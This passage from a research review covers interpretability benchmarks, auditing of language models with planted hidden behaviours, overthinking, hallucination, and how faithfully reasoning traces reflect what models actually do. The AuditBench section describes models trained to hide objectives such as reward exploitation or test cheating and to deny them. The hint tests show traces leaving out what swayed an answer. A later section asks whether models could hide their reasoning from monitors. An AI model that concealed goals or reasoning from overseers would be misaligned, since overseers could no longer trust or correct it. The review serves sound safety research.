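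f = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full network − m with everything ablated)

If the three values are 4, 1 and 5, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. A circuit can score well just by including nearly all of the network, so MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. One summary score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, which is higher when a method finds parts that help the model. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower when the circuit matches the model more closely, including its mistakes, and a perfect score is zero.

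A refinement of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate every connection's effect, performed best overall. The refinement averages the gradients over several steps between two inputs, so the estimate depends less on the network being linear.

Mueller and colleagues could check directly whether a method ranked the planted circuit's true connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. The table compares these results with scores for how well the full model is matched on the gift task, where lower is better.

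| Method | Planted circuit | Match, GPT-2 Small | Match, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Refined, steps between inputs (overall winner) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Refined, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

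The two kinds of score disagree badly. Information flow routes never intervenes on the network; it includes a connection when one component's output resembles the next one's input. It matched Llama's behaviour worse than random circuits did, yet recovered the planted circuit as well as the overall winner did. Exact patching matched GPT-2 Small's behaviour best but did worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because exact patching is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time. The ranking could easily change with another planted circuit, since only one was used. Still, this is the only column with a known answer, and it gives little reason to assume that the most faithful circuit is the true one.

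The second track tests methods for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm, such as the carry in addition, and scores them by interchange-intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search did best overall, and SAE features did no better than the model's plain neurons. For the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy across layers was 54% for distributed alignment search, 47% for a selection of plain neurons and 38% for a selection of SAE features. In Gemma 2 2B, all three scored between 31% and 33%.

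Nobody knows whether Llama uses a carry variable, so this track measures agreement with a hypothesis. In a competition built on MIB, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) credits large gains on this track to methods with nonlinear maps. Given Sutter and colleagues' theorem about flexible maps, it is unclear from the score how much of the gain reflects a better description of the model and how much comes from the map itself. The gains on the circuit track, which came from combining several methods and discarding unstable components, are easier to trust.

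*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a newer testbed, a model made easier to study by allowing only a few neurons in each group to be active at once. Given descriptions of this model's neurons, a language model predicted where they were active with 87% accuracy, compared with 57% for the neurons of a small ordinary model and 50% for guessing. But the model's actual workings are still unknown, so explanations of it can't be checked against them. The accuracy score is also similar to the kind that failed to distinguish trained from random networks in Heap and colleagues' experiments, so random copies of the sparse model would be a useful comparison.

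### Finding a planted behaviour

In the remaining tests, researchers hide a behaviour in a model and an investigator tries to find it. These open-ended searches are closer to real audits than most detectors are. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that existing detectors generally require the behaviour to be specified in advance.

Early auditing games used human teams, and in one from 2025, three of the four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward. Such games are slow, and players who know the answer cannot play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the humans with an AI agent and trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to be its targets. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from conversations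 that demonstrate it, and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all 56 not to confess, some with a milder method and others with a stronger one.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format.

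Internal tools helped much less, and only on some targets. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering the target towards honesty had the lowest overall success rate, 22.3%, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

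SAEs clearly helped in one case, where the targets were hostile to AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with an SAE, which showed it features related to AI policy. With the best tools that used only the target's text, it succeeded in 15. In another case, the SAE showed features for the format of programming-contest problems, a strong clue that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The low scores are therefore partly due to the agent missing clues, and a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same tools.

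In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. Adding the adapter to the AuditBench models gave the agent a 59% success rate, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads or changes activations. The figures for the older tools differ slightly from those of Sheshadri and colleagues, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The method also worked better on newly added behaviours. For two behaviours, the adapter reported correctly 22% and 26% of the time when the behaviour had been added after the adapter's training, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the model had it all along.

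Models trained to have a known behaviour do not always show it reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required each of 13 AuditBench models to show its supposed behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven met both conditions. The paper's detection method worked on all seven, but this does not show whether it would work in subtler cases. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the success of an interpretability method varies enormously with how researchers trained the behaviour into the model, mostly without a pattern that holds across models and methods.

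### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether the tools also help with behaviours that nobody planted. An AI agent looked through a model's responses for something odd, then edited the prompt in several ways to see which edits removed it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had parameters named "max" and "min" that did not do what their names suggest. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts.

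Each such experiment shows whether a particular edit changes the behaviour. A second agent had to predict the result from the transcript, with or without a tool for reading the model's activations. The three tools tested were SAEs and two kinds of model trained to describe activations in words. All three had been useful on planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. This was true for predictors from three companies, even after an overnight attempt to find better prompts and settings.

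Karvonen and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces even when the prompt is unrelated to it, so an investigator can look for a concept that does not belong. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually in the prompt. The tools' outputs tended to include both that cause and the behaviour but almost never linked them. For one tool, an explicit statement that the cause led to the behaviour appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

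This is strong evidence against assuming that success on planted behaviours carries over, but it covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because intervening on the model comes close to running the experiment the agent is supposed to predict. They also chose behaviours whose causes can be isolated by editing the prompt, and internal tools might be more useful where this is impossible.

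### What carries over to long traces

Controls that use random networks carry over best to reasoning models. A random network cannot write a sensible trace, but a researcher can feed it one that the reasoning model wrote. If a probe predicts from the middle of a trace whether the final answer will be right, and works nearly as well on a random network that reads the same text, it is probably picking up words such as "wait", or an answer already written in the trace. Comparing against the base model is also useful, because it shows how much of the result was there before the model was trained to reason.

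The benchmark results carry over less well to reasoning models. MIB scores single-token answers, and its circuit track left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic task because those models write numbers one digit at a time. The AuditBench models are ordinary chat models with one added behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues ran their main experiments with reasoning switched off, but they repeated the tool comparison on a reasoning model and again found no benefit. For now, evidence that these tools are useful on traces of ten thousand tokens has to come from direct tests on such traces.

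None of these benchmarks has a known answer for the process behind a long trace. Such a benchmark would need a model built to reason in a known way, so that its designers knew when it used a number it had written and when it recalculated that number. In the pens problem, they would know whether the 380 came from the written 95 or from a hidden sum of 36 and 59. Training a model on deliberately corrupted traces provides part of this knowledge. The experimenter knows that the text is wrong, but not what the network computes instead.

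## What models write and how they fail

Researchers can learn a lot about long traces without examining the model's internals. They can label what the model writes, count its mistakes, and see which features of a trace correlate with wrong answers. These findings can't establish how the network works, but any explanation of the mechanism has to be consistent with them.

### The structure of a trace

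*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes R1's traces as a sequence of phases. As Hu and colleagues summarise it, the model defines the problem, breaks it into parts, goes back over its work one or more times, and settles on an answer. Other groups label single sentences, for example as making a plan or expressing uncertainty, and count which types tend to follow which. Others draw the trace as a tree that branches wherever the model tries another approach. In the tree studies that Hu and colleagues cite, reasoning models explored and checked more than base models. They did better mainly because they tried more varied approaches, and less because they made fewer mistakes per step. In graph studies, which group similar steps, reasoning models return to earlier groups more often.

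All of this depends on the labels, and in the earlier schemes these were rarely checked by several people. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had several people check the labels for a more detailed scheme. They split a trace into steps of a sentence or less, sort the steps into eight types, and connect them with 14 kinds of link. In the pens problem, "36 + 59 = 95" would be a reasoning step with an "infer" link to "95 × 4 = 380". If the model then wrote "let me check that sum", that would be a planning step with a "verify" link from the sum.

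Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces by hand, with two people working separately on each. Their agreement was 0.89 for step types and 0.92 for links, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They had designed the scheme themselves, so outsiders might agree less. Two Gemini models then labelled 1,260 traces from five models, on competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics. The automatic labels were compared with the hand labels using F1, which penalises both missed and spurious labels. They scored 0.87 for step types but only 0.65 for links. The link score rose to 0.87 on 30 traces where people had corrected the automatic labels, but people who start from automatic labels will probably keep many of them, which would raise the score.

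With that caution about links, the traces of different reasoning models look very similar. Lee and colleagues compared how often each combination of steps and links occurs, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. The distance was 0.010 between R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and 0.083 between their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B.

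The models also checked themselves more often in the middle of a solution than at the end, about 19 times per trace compared with 6. When such a check led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Steps that drew a positive remark, such as "looks good", were correct 78% of the time, compared with 46% for steps that drew a negative one.

Of the erroneous steps, 79.6% had no path of links to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% led to a correct answer and 14.4% to a wrong one. An explanation of why a model fails therefore has to identify the errors that the answer depends on. However, the links describe how the text reads, and they correspond poorly to measured causal effects between steps.

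### Overthinking

A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after further reasoning has stopped helping or started to do harm. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) give the best-known demonstration in *Does Thinking More always Help?* They took small models distilled from R1 and replaced the end marker with "Wait" whenever a model tried to end its trace. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000. But the models were repeatedly forced to continue after they had finished, which is an unusual condition, so the result does not show that the traces they write on their own are too long.

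Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, avoided the problem by cutting natural traces short. They took 16 traces per question from each of six open models, stopped each trace about every 256 tokens, and had the model answer 16 times from each stopping point. The peak is the earliest point with the highest accuracy. They then computed:

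Overthinking ratio = 1 − (tokens up to the peak) / (tokens in the full trace)

Accuracy loss = accuracy at the peak − accuracy at the end

On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 percentage points below the peak. A larger share of tokens after the peak did not mean a larger loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 61.4% came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

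These numbers probably overstate the harm, because the peak is chosen in hindsight. If a model has a 50% chance of being right at each of 33 stopping points, and 16 answers are sampled at each, the highest-scoring point will average about 75%. The formula then gives a loss of about 25 percentage points, even though the model's underlying accuracy never changed. This effect is largest when accuracy is middling and disappears when the model is always right, which may partly explain why the loss is so small on MATH-500.

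Changes in accuracy between neighbouring stopping points depend less on hindsight. Early in a trace, gains were more common than losses. Later, most steps changed nothing, and in some late stretches losses outnumbered gains. This is good evidence that many later steps are unnecessary, but weaker evidence that they reduce accuracy.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish verbose overthinking, where the model reaches the right answer and keeps it, from harmful overthinking, where it reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one. They tested models that reason about images, forcing an answer after every line of the trace. Harmful overthinking occurred on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-answer questions. Lucky guesses should be more common in multiple choice, so the lower rate there is evidence against luck as the explanation for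 the early right answers, though the free-answer questions may also have been harder. In 4,842 harmful traces, the model mostly went wrong through faulty logic or by reinterpreting the picture, and seldom through arithmetic.

### Do long traces cause errors?

Models write longer traces and make more mistakes on hard problems, so length and error would correlate even if length did no harm. Comparing traces for the same question controls for difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions needed longer traces, but within a question the correct traces were typically shorter than the incorrect ones.

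Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, found that longer traces were less often correct in most of ten reasoning models. They generated 16 traces per question and subtracted each question's average from length and correctness before correlating them. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a graph and mark the attempts the reasoning model abandoned. The share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted errors more consistently than length did, in all ten models and in both mathematics and science. Choosing the trace with the lowest share from 64 candidates raised accuracy on AIME by up to 10%.

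Two attempts at the same question can still differ in difficulty, because a model that starts badly has more to do and is more likely to fail. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) therefore looked for pairs of natural traces that answered the same question using the same plan, with one trace at least 1.5 times as long as the other. One language model judged whether the plans matched, and a second checked its verdicts.

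For Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but it shrank to about zero within matched pairs. Across 13 reasoning models trained independently of DeepSeek's R1-distilled models, the longer trace in a pair was half a percentage point less accurate on MATH-500. For the R1-distilled models, it was 1.9 points more accurate, and the extra text in the more accurate traces contained more checking.

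Wordiness seems harmless in the matched pairs, but these leave out the cases in which a model uses its extra tokens to drop one plan for another, which Feng and colleagues' measure detects. Abandoned attempts might cause later errors, or they might only be a sign that the solution was already going badly. Researchers have to edit the traces to find out which.

The pattern also depends on the question and the model. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions that a model solves some of the time, where accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct traces. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that unusually long traces were a sign of failure for R1 and its distilled models but hardly at all for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which still got 84.4% right in the longest tenth of its traces. Much of the work on overthinking uses R1's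 distilled models, so its findings may not generalise to other models.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The "complete accuracy collapse" in Quanta Magazine's account comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The Apple team used four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

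Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The non-reasoning versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and accuracy fell to zero for all of them on large ones. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were far from their limit of 64,000 tokens. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

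Critics replied that the test measured something else. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in preliminary tests. The full list of 32,767 moves would fit in 64,000 tokens only if each move averaged less than two tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the original puzzles had no solution. But lack of space cannot explain all the failures, because the same paper reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi drops sharply at around eight disks, which need only 255 moves.

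*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offered a better explanation. It relabelled the Tower of Hanoi disks at random, so that memorised solutions were useless, and found the same collapse. The results fitted a build-up of small random errors, which can make a model fail even when it has learned the correct method. In the simplest version of this idea, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes the 255 moves for eight disks in 77% of attempts and the 1,023 moves for ten disks in only 36%.

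Later models do better on at least some of these puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at rearranging stacks of blocks, another of the four puzzles. The number of thinking tokens Gemini 3.0 Pro uses grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan, with no sign of the earlier drop in effort. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, argues that accuracy still collapses once a puzzle is long enough. That may well be true when models write out moves one by one, but it is weak evidence about the general reasoning ability of models that have since solved open problems in mathematics.

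### Hallucination

A model hallucinates when it presents false information as fact. DeepSeek reported that R1 did better than its predecessor on a factual test, while OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated more than o1. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that differences in training explain these contrasting results. It compares reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. The table shows some of the results, with the percentage of correct answers from the counterpart first and then from the reasoning model.

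| Reasoning training | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT only | R1-distilled Llama 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
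| SFT only | R1-distilled Llama 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

The pattern is suggestive, but Yao and colleagues compared released models, which differ in much more than their training recipe. They compared R1 with the finished chat model DeepSeek-V3 because they could not run R1's base model. They compared Qwen3-32B with the same model with reasoning switched off, so that comparison does not measure the effect of training. Accuracy also does not measure hallucination directly, because a model that gets stuck in a loop and never answers is counted as wrong even though it has asserted nothing. In 17.8% of the wrong SimpleQA answers from DeepMath-Zero, a model trained only by reinforcement learning, the trace kept repeating the same flawed idea.

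Other results conflict with this. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and they consider the question open. *PhantomBench* (2026) also found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in non-reasoning ones. However, a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate, and GPT-OSS-20B did better at the medium setting than at the low one.

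*HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a simulated world, gives similar results. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% to 5.0% of cases whether its reasoning was off, low, medium or high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% with maximum thinking, mostly because its rate on questions about causes rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. So longer reasoning has at most a modest effect in these tests. Training could still affect how often a model hallucinates, but this comparison can't detect that because switching a model's reasoning off doesn't undo its training.

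### Answers that contradict the trace

Sometimes a model reaches one answer in its reasoning and then gives another. Yao and colleagues asked a distilled DeepSeek model which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers. In its reasoning trace, the model settled without much confidence on Freddie Keppard, the benchmark's reference answer, but it then answered "Fred Hager".

Such mismatches are rare. Yao and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, check wrong answers from one model of each recipe. It found a mismatch in 1.0% of them for the model with both stages of training, 1.0% to 1.7% for the distilled one, and 4.3% to 4.6% for DeepMath-Zero. They looked only at wrong answers, so they would have missed cases where a model wrote a wrong sum and then correctly answered 380. The 6.0% of errors that Lee and colleagues found feeding into correct answers may include such cases.

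### Hints that the trace leaves out

A trace can agree with the model's answer and still omit what decided the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one that points to a particular option. If the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues introduced the current version of the test in 2025, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main result, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and R1 in 39%.

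Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer and changed the model's choice in 10,276 cases. A Claude model judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters explained almost none of this variation.

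The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its result in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit and the judge more lenient, and that the model may have been updated in the meantime. A second method of judging the same traces, which began with a search for key phrases, gave 82.6% overall and raised the figure for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The results depend heavily on whether a trace only has to mention the hint or must visibly rely on it, so it would be unwise to quote any of these percentages as *the* faithfulness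 of a model.

The design also counts some chance switches as influence that the model failed to acknowledge. Any change to a prompt can make a model switch answers, and some of those switches will be to the hinted option by chance. This probably matters most for weak hints, such as the earlier conversation, which changed few answers. Replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence would show how often this happens.

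*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the interpretation, arguing from tests on small chat models that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to examine option C first, and the reasons it then writes down might be what produces the answer. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because the hint test shows that a trace is an incomplete record of what influenced the answer, but not that the written steps played no part in producing it.

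### What a monitor can learn from traces

An incomplete trace may still be useful to someone monitoring a model for misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. One reason is that traces can include information that the answers omit. In Young's data, by a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

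A trace can reveal less when the model doesn't need to write one, because whatever produces the answer can then happen without any text for a monitor to read. When Caldarella and colleagues made their models answer immediately, the open model R1-VL got 79.6% of questions about diagrams right, compared with 80.3% with its usual reasoning. But on MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems, answering immediately lowered its score from 52.8% to 26.2%. GPT-5.5's results on *HalluWorld* were the same with reasoning on or off.

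Another worry is that models might learn to disguise what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their traces, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Telling them someone was monitoring the trace raised compliance slightly. OpenAI said it would report this measure alongside monitorability for future frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

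The finding is reassuring about deliberate disguise, though OpenAI notes that following a style instruction is only a proxy for hiding a bad intention. It is less reassuring about omission, because the models in the hint tests left out what had influenced them without being told to.

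## Experiments that change the written reasoning

Researchers test whether abandoned attempts cause errors or only accompany them by changing the trace and observing what the model does next. They can delete a sentence, replace it, have the model generate it again, or cut the trace short and prompt the model for an answer. These experiments seem similar but often give different results.

### How to measure the importance of a sentence

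Simply deleting a sentence has an obvious flaw. The model wrote the rest of the trace with that sentence in view, so its effects remain in the later text. Resampling avoids this by throwing the later text away:

1. Cut the trace just before sentence S and have the model write the rest many times. Some continuations will begin with a sentence that means much the same as S, and others with something different.
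2. Cut the trace just after S and again have the model write the rest many times.
3. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

In the pens problem, S might be "I should add the two numbers first". Suppose 70 of 100 continuations that start just after S end in 380, compared with 52 of 100 that start just before it. S seems to raise accuracy by 18 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.52 × 0.48/100), or about 0.07, so the true effect could plausibly be from 5 to 31 points.

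The 18 points also understate the effect, because the model often writes S again when resampled. Suppose 40 of the 100 continuations from before S begin with an equivalent sentence, and 28 of those end in 380. The other 60 begin differently, and 24 of those end in 380. Comparing S with only those 60 gives 70% against 40%, a difference of 30 points with a standard error of about 8. But if only five continuations had begun differently, the standard error would be about 22 points. Resampling therefore reveals little about a sentence the model nearly always writes.

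When there are many possible answers, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical:

importance(S) = sum over answers a of p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when the model writes something other than S, and q(a) is the share when S is present. If we treat all wrong answers as a single answer, the example gives 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.70) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.30), or about 0.19. Even if S had no effect on the answers, noise would make this number positive, about 0.01 on average for two sets of 100 continuations.

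### Which sentences matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model distilled from R1. They chose ten competition problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, took one correct and one incorrect trace for each, and drew 100 continuations at each sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer most. Calculations and recalled facts, which made up more than half of the sentences, affected it less. The pattern was similar in a second distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

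An older method, also used in the studies of overthinking, forces the model to answer after each sentence and gives a different ranking, in which calculations matter most. One of the 20 traces shows why the two methods disagree. The model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, it suggests converting the number to decimal first, which eventually leads it to the correct answer, 19.

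The chance of a correct answer, as measured by resampling after each sentence, falls over sentences 6 to 12 and then jumps at sentence 13. Forced answering misses the jump because it measures whether the model can already state the answer, and at that point the model has not yet done the conversion.

The average trace in this study had 144 sentences. Testing each one separately at the usual 5% level would flag about seven of them even if none had any effect. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, dealt with this problem by looking at the whole series of estimates. They measure importance as an "advantage", a term from reinforcement learning:

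advantage(S) = share of continuations from after S that reach the original answer − share from before S that do

In the example this is 0.18, assuming the original answer was 380. Unlike the KL divergence, it can be positive or negative, and it is unaffected by shifts among irrelevant answers. They sampled 50 continuations at each step of traces from small Qwen3 models, mostly with thinking mode off. They modelled the shares as flat stretches separated by jumps, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure its jump exceeded 0.1.

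Only 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with thinking off were consequential, and the share was even lower with thinking on. In correct traces, steps that expressed doubt were among the most likely to be consequential in both modes, as Bogdan and colleagues would expect, but calculations were also among the most likely with thinking on.

The other 98% of steps may still contribute to the answer. If a model always solves the pens problem, the share of correct continuations is 100% both before and after "36 + 59 = 95", so the sentence's advantage is zero even if the multiplication depends on it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, but one of their conclusions seems to overlook it. With thinking on, the share of traces with a high chance of success throughout rose from 24% to 61%, and they infer that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". The resampled continuations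 still contain all the later reasoning, however, so a high chance of success at the start shows only that the model will reliably reason its way to the answer, which it may not have yet.

### When the answer becomes available

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering to find the point where a model can state its final answer. They cut each trace after every sentence, closed the reasoning block, and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They recorded p_i, the probability of the model's most likely next token after i sentences.

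The threshold is halfway between p with no trace and p with the full trace. Below it, the model has no guess. Above it, the model's guess is final if it matches the answer given after the full trace, and intermediate otherwise. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in p, p_i − p_(i−1). If p goes 0.20, 0.25, 0.90, 0.95, the boundary is the sentence that raises it from 0.25 to 0.90.

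Every trace has a largest rise, so a boundary is a meaningful finding only if it is sharp. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the dataset. After the boundary, the models often questioned and rechecked the answer but did not change it. These results cover only problems on which reasoning helped, because Scalena and colleagues dropped traces where the model was right without any reasoning or gained less than 0.5 in confidence.

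They describe the text after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no influence on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME traces by up to 5 and forced an answer:

| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes after the boundary | Same answer, changes before it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The comparison is uneven because changes after the boundary left the earlier reasoning intact for the model to read, whereas for changes before the boundary the researchers had removed the later text, so the model had no chance to correct the mistake. Even with the earlier reasoning intact, changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of cases, so the model does read the later text. That text may add nothing when it confirms the answer, but it can do harm when it is wrong.

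The practical result is more convincing. A probe can detect the boundary and stop the trace there. On MATH-500, stopping there saved a median of 35% of the tokens for GPT-OSS-20B, 48% for Qwen3-14B and 55% for Gemma. On the other datasets, it saved between 6% and 55%. Scalena and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy, which fits Guan and colleagues' finding that most tokens come after accuracy has peaked.

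The sharp boundary is compatible with the gradual change that Du and colleagues found in Qwen3-1.7B. When the model reached a wrong answer with thinking on, its chance of ending there rose gradually in 59% of traces and suddenly in 24%. A model can become gradually more likely to reach an answer as it makes several choices of plan, but be able to state that answer only when it finishes the calculation.

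### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Many tools have a language model read a trace and grade its steps. Du and colleagues tested whether a model can tell from reading which steps affect the final answer. In one geometry trace, the model that wrote the trace suggested that it had made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. Later it suggested, in similar words, that it had put point A in the wrong place. This second suggestion uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

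They scored the judges by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a judge ranks consequential steps above the rest. Random ranking would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the measurements of each step's importance are noisy. To estimate a realistic ceiling, they used half of the continuations to predict the labels computed from the other half. The best ordinary judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored about a ninth of that ceiling.

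Models trained for the task did better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. On those traces, they scored 0.28 to 0.30 on held-out problems, about half the ceiling of roughly 0.6. They scored only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a correct answer, where the ceiling was 0.51 to 0.64. Part of the success on wrong-answer traces may be because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer.

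A likely reason for the poor results is that a step's importance depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which a single trace does not show. Even an insightful step is unimportant if the model would have reached it in every continuation. The results therefore do not show that language models are bad at judging whether a step is correct.

### How sentences depend on each other

A sentence may also matter because of its effect on later sentences. Bogdan and colleagues first looked for this effect in the model's attention. They found heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, and called them receiver heads. Ablating 512 of these heads, more than a quarter of the total, lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%, while ablating 512 other heads in the same layers lowered it to 37.3%. With 256 heads ablated, accuracy was 48.8% for receiver heads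 and 52.7% for the others. These results are too close to distinguish, so the evidence that receiver heads are special is modest.

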